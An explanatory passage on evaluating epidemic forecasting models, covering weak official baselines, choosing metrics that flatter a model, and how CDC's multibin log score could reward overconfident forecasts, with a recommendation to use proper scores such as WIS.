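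Yaari and colleagues chose their two-year average for Mozambique partly because health officials there can already produce it. Finch and colleagues' seasonal baseline resembles the threshold that Singapore uses to monitor dengue.

The official forecasting rule can also be a weak benchmark. If the seasonal level is stable, a three-year average has an RMSE about 12% higher than an 18-year average, so a model could beat an official three-year rule just by learning the longer average. A study should therefore compare the model with both the official rule and the strongest simple forecast. If the model beats only the official rule, the department should switch to the simple forecast instead of adopting the model.

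### Measures chosen to flatter a model

The more measures a study uses, the easier it is to find one on which the model outperforms the benchmark. In the D-MOSS evaluation, the system's advantage over the seasonal average was 38% on peak timing, 18% on RMSE and zero on trajectory. Its four decisions, four outbreak thresholds and two issue months give 32 combinations, each with several scores. The evaluators reported weak results as well as strong ones, but a developer selling a forecasting system could publish only the best.

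A measure designed for usefulness can reward dishonest forecasts. To give credit for close forecasts, CDC's influenza challenges once used a score that counted probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. Suppose a forecaster believes three neighbouring values have chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the score adds up the probability within one step of the outcome. An honest forecast scores 0.7 if either end value occurs, while claiming certainty about the middle value scores 1 whichever of the three occurs. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019) describes it as unlikely that any team did this knowingly, but warns that tuning a model to the score could produce the same result by accident. It recommends proper scores as the main measure, supplemented by measures that are easier to interpret.

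The same order suits a comparison with the seasonal naive forecast. The researcher should always report average error, preferably with WIS, because it covers every week and is harder to tailor to one model. The researcher can add one or two measures tied to a named decision, fixed before scoring, and apply them to the seasonal references too. If a model has a higher average error but a better hit rate, its developer should state how much worse a missed outbreak must be than a false alarm for the model to be worth using.
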